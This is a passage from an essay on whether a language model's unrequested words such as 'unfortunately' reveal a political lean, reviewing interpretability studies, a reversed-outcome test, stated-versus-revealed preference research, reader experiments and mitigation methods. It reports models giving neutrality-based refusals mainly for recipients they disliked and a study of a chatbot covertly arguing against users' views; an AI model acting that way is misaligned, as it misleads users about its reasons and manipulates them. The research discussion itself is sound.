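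A more serious challenge is that word associations alone can produce some of the evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the part of the study that identifies emotions in stories, but with older word vectors instead of a language model's activations. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and a story is represented by the average of its words' vectors. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used new ones written under the same instructions. The method chose the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. It can work because a story about grief uses other words associated with grief even if the word "grief" never appears.

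So being able to read an emotion from Claude's activations is weak evidence of an attitude. Two other results are harder to explain this way. In the first, a user reports taking Tylenol, and changing the dose from safe to dangerous changed the activity of the emotion vectors, although the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The second is steering, which Barenholtz says word vectors cannot test.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, so an active "sad" vector need not be about Claude. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and an apparently steady mood could come from the model repeatedly activating the same concept.

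The absence of a lasting mood doesn't rule out a disposition. People who dislike cruelty are not angry all day, but they reliably become angry when they see it. The test is whether similar events produce similar reactions. Zare (2026) notes in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the Anthropic study found the vectors work for different speakers and stories, but did not establish that they work in the same way across subjects. A vector that responds to a dying dog may respond quite differently to a vote in the Senate. Zare also notes that nobody has systematically tested whether the vectors still work when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

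Zare would also require more before speaking of a model's character, including a history that carries over from one episode to the next and something like a body to give it a stake in events. Those conditions may be reasonable for character in Aristotle's sense, but a disposition that falls well short of them would be enough to slant a model's answers about politics.

### A test with reversed outcomes

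Testing the word itself doesn't require access to a model's activations. The main difficulty is that people write "unfortunately" more often about bills that failed than about bills that passed, so a model with no political lean could do the same.

Suppose bill A would cap emissions and bill B would ban such caps. A researcher invents two short, neutral legislative records for each bill, one in which it failed and one in which it passed, and asks a model to explain what happened in each. The table shows the share of answers that contain "unfortunately", again with invented numbers.

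| | Bill failed | Bill passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A (cap emissions) | 9% | 3% | 6 points |
| Bill B (ban caps) | 8% | 4% | 4 points |

Someone who tested only bill A would find the word three times as often after failure as after success, and might conclude that the model wanted the cap. But the model also regrets the failure of bill B, which would have banned it. The word "failed" attracts "unfortunately" in both cases, and only the difference between the two gaps depends on what the bills would do:

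(9 − 3) − (8 − 4) = 6 − 4 = 2 points

If the model only had a habit of expressing regret at failure, the gaps would be equal and the result would be zero. If it only favoured the cap, it would express more regret about bill B passing than failing, so the second gap would be negative. In this example the average gap is 5 points, so the habit is much stronger than the preference for the cap.

The same numbers show how little a single "unfortunately" reveals. If the four situations are equally common, the percentages for the word add up to 24, of which 17 come from bills that failed. A reader who saw only the word and guessed that the bill had failed would be right 71% of the time. Supporters of the cap would be sorry if A failed or B passed, and these account for 9 + 4 = 13 of the 24. A reader who guessed that the outcome was bad for the cap would therefore be right only 54% of the time.

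A difference of 2 points is also hard to detect. With 1,000 answers in each of the four situations, its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.9. The researcher would need roughly 4,400 answers in each situation for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true difference of 2 points from zero. Most people couldn't read all 17,600 answers, but a model could easily write them and a program could easily search them.

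More answers about the same two bills can't show that the lean is general, because Bill A may have sounded more popular, or its record may have mentioned more people who would benefit. The test needs many pairs of bills, on subjects such as energy, wildlife and pollution. If the difference favours environmental protection in 27 of 30 pairs, the model has a consistent lean. If it favours protection in 16 pairs and goes the other way in 14, the 2 points for the first pair were probably an accident.

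The researcher should also vary the wording. "The ban on caps failed" and "Congress kept its power to cap emissions" can describe the same event, but only the first contains "failed". If a model writes "unfortunately" with the first description and not with the second, it is responding to the word "failed". The researcher should repeat the test in several languages too, given what Buyl and colleagues found. Counting "thankfully" is another check, because a model that favours the cap should use it more when bill B fails than when bill A does.

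### Whether the words predict choices

A model could pass all these tests and satisfy only the weak reading. On the strong reading, a model that writes "unfortunately" about the defeat of environmental bills will also favour the environment when it chooses, for example, which charity to recommend or which of two speeches to write. No published study seems to have compared evaluative words with such choices. The nearest research compares stated preferences (what a model says it prefers) with revealed preferences (what it chooses).

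*Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics, where researchers have long known that people's choices often differ from what they say they want. An unrequested "unfortunately" doesn't fit either category well. It expresses an evaluation, but nobody asked for the model's preference, so the word may be less influenced by what would be an acceptable answer. That could make it more informative than a reply to a questionnaire, or it could be only a turn of phrase.

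The evidence that a model's words reveal a disposition is strongest for advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice matched their stated preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This result is less impressive because the two questions are nearly the same, and because the user's message acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to express a preference.

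Their data on refusals bear more directly on evaluative wording. All five models refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less, and three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. These three appealed to neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least liked quarter of recipients. For the most liked quarter, they did so in only 1% to 2% of refusals and nearly always said that the decision was personal. Nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences, yet the preferences were visible in how they phrased refusals. It is therefore plausible that a model's use of "unfortunately" also reflects its preferences.

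Preferences have much less effect on how well models work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on more complex tasks.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a stricter version of this experiment. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The models' rankings of these outcomes predicted 94% of their other choices between outcomes. But judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in only 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable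 from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they could have tried harder.

These results limit the strong reading but don't refute it. A disposition could affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Plainly harmful causes did affect the work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

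Other comparisons have found larger gaps between words and decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. "Unfortunately" could also reflect an association that does not carry over to the model's decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' answers to questions did not reliably predict the outcomes of games they later played, especially how much money they won for themselves.

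The gap between the values a model states and the values its choices imply depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in moral dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which removed its weaker preferences from the stated ranking. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

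A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference that it would not otherwise express. Evaluative words in ordinary answers avoid this problem, since a model can always leave them out. A researcher who wants to compare these words with a model's choices should also let the model decline to choose, and report how often it does.

The comparison should also take the words and the behaviour from separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that models' stated intentions predict their behaviour when both occur in the same conversation, but notes that a model may only be staying consistent with the earlier text. If a model has just written "unfortunately, the cap failed", that sentence alone could lead it to recommend donating to an environmental group.

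A match between words and choices might not be specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24). The answers seemed to reflect how AI assistants generally behave, but not how the models differed from one another. Wang and colleagues found that models' preferences among types of question were also similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models.

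Asking a model about its own habits is an unreliable way to learn them. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described their typical behaviour in everyday tasks, and their descriptions matched what they most often did only 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. A better test would be whether Claude's use of "unfortunately" predicts Claude's recommendations more accurately than Gemini's use of the word does. If Gemini's use predicted them equally well, the pattern would reveal little about Claude in particular. It would be a tendency of AI assistants in general, probably learned from similar text and similar raters, though it would still matter to users, who would encounter it in both products.

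## What the words do to readers and what removing them changes

If "unfortunately" has no effect on readers, developers have little reason to remove it. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a factual answer that contains the word and others the same answer without it, then comparing what the two groups believe about the event, how much they trust the model and how much they like the answer. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The most similar experiments changed a few words in a headline or the slant of a whole text.

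### Swapping a few words

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether milder wording would make liberal headlines more credible to conservatives. They took ten opinion headlines, with subheadings, from the American news channel MSNBC that conservatives had trusted least in a pilot. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotional words with less intense ones. For example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" in a headline about Donald Trump's "new attack on the Civil Rights Act".

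Each of 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, some in the original wording and some in the milder one. The milder wording raised trust by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), so any real benefit was probably below a fifth of a point. Readers also found the milder headlines no less biased and were no more willing to consider the writer's perspective.

Other conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the milder ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. People can evidently notice the difference when they see both, but a chatbot's user normally sees only one.

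This is the best evidence that a single evaluative word has little effect, but the headlines were opinionated to begin with. The instructions required each new word to stay emotive, and the milder headline still contained the accusation that Trump permitted discrimination. Deleting "unfortunately" from an otherwise neutral answer would remove all of its explicit evaluation, which could have a larger effect. Feroz and Kunst also asked readers about trust and openness, but not about what they believed had happened.

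### Trust in the source

Loaded wording can have a larger effect on trust when it shows which side the speaker is on. In experiments that PsyPost describes, people trusted speakers who described political events in their own party's language, and rated those who used the other party's language as less trustworthy, less moral and more closed-minded. Using "unfortunately" about a failed climate bill could likewise please the bill's supporters and put off its opponents.

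Readers may have to notice evaluative wording before it affects their trust. *The Impact of Highlighting Subjective Language on Perceived News Trustworthiness* reports that highlighting the subjective sentences in news articles modestly lowered trust in 1,334 reader evaluations. The effect varied a lot across articles and readers.

A loss of trust can also make readers less willing to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Someone who takes "unfortunately" as a sign of bias might doubt the facts in the rest of the answer, though one adverb is much weaker evidence of bias than an explicit warning.

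### Summaries that lean one way

The evidence for an effect on belief is stronger when a whole text is slanted. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, each kind of summary moved attitudes in the direction of its emphasis by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries emphasising harms clearly changed support for related policies.

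The experiment shows that people can change their minds after reading a short AI text that doesn't openly try to persuade them. It can't show what effect the wording had, because these summaries also gave readers different information.

Even a model's default wording may have some effect. In an experiment that Daniel Karell discussed with PsyPost, people read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's accounts of two historical events. The default AI accounts led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's. Karell was surprised to find any effect and thought it probably depended on the events being unfamiliar. People already have firm views on events such as the September 11 attacks, so a summary of those would probably have changed nothing.

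*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no such detectable effect when models conversed naturally with voters about current policy. The data ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Models told to argue for one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models left to converse naturally. The finding on natural conversations may differ from Karell's because most voters have already heard arguments about current policies.

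A positive slant may also affect what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the positive framing that models added. Here too, the whole text changed. A review is also meant to help someone decide, unlike an account of a failed bill.

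### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments tested people after a single text or conversation, but regular users read a model's answers for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer test with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

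Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a two-option question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that short survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

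Covert argument should persuade people more than a stray "sadly", which gives them no reason to change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI's advantage over human persuaders came from supplying more information quickly. Once coached, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the same conclusion with conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI told to persuade. But an AI told to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterargument had much less effect. An unexplained "sadly" is closer to this last approach, though it isn't even a sustained attempt to persuade.

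The effect of one evaluative word is therefore probably well below 1 percentage point, and it could be zero. However, the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. If that was rare, the 1-point shift may reflect only a few arguments over the eight weeks.

### Small effects on many people

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and notes that this can still matter in a close race. If 50 million voters use the same model and its wording moves 0.1% of them from one side to the other, those 50,000 people change the margin by 100,000 votes.

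*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues in general terms that biases built into chatbots can influence users who don't notice them. But this influence would add up across a large public only if it had some effect on each person and consistently favoured the same side. A general habit of calling the failure of bills "unfortunate", whichever side proposed them, would not consistently favour one side.

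An effect this small would be nearly impossible to measure directly. On a question on which people are evenly split, an experiment would need two groups of about 3.9 million people each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Researchers can therefore show that the effect is small, but they probably can't show that it is too small to matter.

### Reading experience

There is less evidence on how evaluative words affect the experience of reading. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had 20 experts rate passages from research papers and versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. The experts found the improved versions more understandable and exciting, although they expressed negative attitudes to language models. GPT-3.5 had changed much more than the evaluative words, so clearer sentences could explain the ratings.

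An exciting style can also make readers remember less. In an experiment with 2,233 people, Trexler found that readers remembered less from typical styles of political news than from a style that put key information about policy and democratic norms first. The typical styles included partisan conflict, jargon, predictions and clickbait. Any of these could have caused the difference, and a single "sadly" is much less distracting.

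### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to reduce evaluative words is to ask the model not to use them. Users can do this, or a developer can add the instruction to every conversation.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a broader instruction to be neutral in a study where 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models. The instruction made answers more ambivalent, users saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that users were also more satisfied.

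The prompts concerned disputed political questions, where a model can become more neutral by presenting both sides. A factual answer about a failed bill may not have two sides to present, so a narrower instruction would suit it better, such as "Don't describe events as good or bad unless I ask." Researchers could measure the instruction's effect by counting evaluative words in answers written with and without it.

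### Asking for attributed views

Another method is to ask the model to attribute evaluations to the people who hold them. In Liu and Ren's experiment, models almost stopped taking positions when asked what experts generally believed.

Feroz and Kunst's second experiment suggests that readers respond to this kind of change. They used the same ten headlines but let o3-mini rewrite whole sentences. The headline about the Civil Rights Act described Trump's "stance" as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned the accusation into a reported opinion. This time the readers were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals, so the change didn't alienate the channel's usual audience.

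Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini simulate each reader, using a matching demographic profile. The table shows, in scale points, how much each kind of rewriting changed the ratings by people and by these simulated readers.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Rewritten sentences: people | Rewritten sentences: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
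| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Openness to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The simulated readers responded to the milder words, but people did not. Five other models made the same mistake. A developer who tested milder wording only on simulated readers would wrongly conclude that it worked.

The gain from rewriting may not come from attribution alone. The instructions also asked for a "conservative communication style", and the new sentences were more hedged. Rewriting may also have changed some of the meaning. Conservative raters who compared the versions said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgements, against 24% for the milder words. "Viewed as" also leaves out who holds the view. A model could avoid this by naming the critics, or by omitting the opinion if the user asked only what happened.

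### Editing afterwards

A second program can edit an answer before the user sees it. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system for AI-written news that finds biased sentences and rewrites them, using models trained on Wikipedia's neutrality edits. Its best combination reduced a detector's estimated probability of bias by 91.5%, which would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.07. But these scores come from a detector, and Feroz and Kunst's simulated readers show how far automatic ratings can differ from human ones.

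Sentence adverbs are easier to remove than other evaluative words. A program can delete "Unfortunately," and capitalise the next word without changing a fact, as long as it leaves quotations alone. Deleting "robbed" from "The council robbed the town of its library" would leave an ungrammatical sentence, so another model would have to rewrite it and might introduce a mistake.

### Penalties in training

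Developers could also lower the reward for answers that contain unrequested evaluation. No published result seems to show how well this works for words like "unfortunately", but the formula for preference training allows a rough estimate. In the earlier example, a slight preference among raters added 0.096 to the reward for answers with "unfortunately". Subtracting 0.2 from that reward would leave those answers at a net disadvantage of 0.104. With a β of 0.1, training would then multiply the original odds of the word appearing by e^(−0.104/0.1), or about 0.35, which would reduce its frequency from 2% of answers to 0.7%.

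A model penalised for writing "unfortunately" could write "regrettably" instead, or choose a loaded verb that the penalty doesn't cover. Using a model judge to find all evaluative phrases would make this harder, but training would then favour any evaluation the judge missed. A broad penalty could also discourage useful warnings, such as "dangerously high" for a potassium level.

If the main worry is political slant, a developer could instead use pairs of bills with opposite aims and penalise a model when its answers express more regret about one side's defeats than the other's. This would allow a generally sympathetic tone. The developer would still need to check the model on new subjects because, as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, training meant to adjust a model's politics can introduce new biases that depend on its supervisors' preferences.

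### When the news is bad for the reader

One objection to removing evaluative words is that flat prose can be unkind or unclear. For example, a patient who doesn't know the jargon may think a "positive" biopsy result is good news, and "unfortunately" would correct that at once. Flat prose about cancer could also seem heartless.

"Unfortunately" tells a patient only that something is wrong, so a plain explanation is clearer, such as "A positive biopsy usually means that the sample contained cancer cells." The word's kindness is harder to replace, but a model can tell the patient "I'm sorry, this must be hard to read" without evaluating anything the patient might see differently. A rule against unrequested judgements can therefore exempt bad news for the user. None of the experiments on wording tested personal bad news, so they give no reason to remove sympathy from such answers.

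### Slant without the words

A more serious objection is that deleting "unfortunately" may remove the only visible sign of a slant but not the slant itself. An answer without evaluative words can still favour one side through its choice of facts. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined news summaries by 27 models for framing, which they define as selective emphasis and omission, and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing than human ones. The results of *Just the Facts* also suggest that a choice of facts can persuade people without evaluative words.

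Readers may also take plain wording as a sign of reliability. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers to trivia questions or look them up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When the AI expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The study tested expressions of certainty and doubt rather than evaluative words, but readers might place the same trust in a slanted answer written in plain prose.

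Visible signs of persuasion can protect people from it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies, with 3,208 people in total, that even a general warning about AI persuasion helped.

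The word "unfortunately" is a much poorer warning than that card. Readers can't tell from it which facts are missing, and it appears in many balanced answers but may be absent from a carefully slanted one. If developers keep the word in the hope that readers will treat it as a warning, they also accept whatever influence it has on readers who don't. They can check the choice of facts separately, for example by asking people on both sides of an issue what an answer left out.

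The objection is stronger for researchers, who can compare thousands of answers and use the words to detect a consistent lean. If a developer edits the words out of finished answers, researchers can still check the unedited versions, if the developer keeps them. Penalizing the words in training leaves no unedited versions, so the developer should run the tests with reversed outcomes before applying the penalty.
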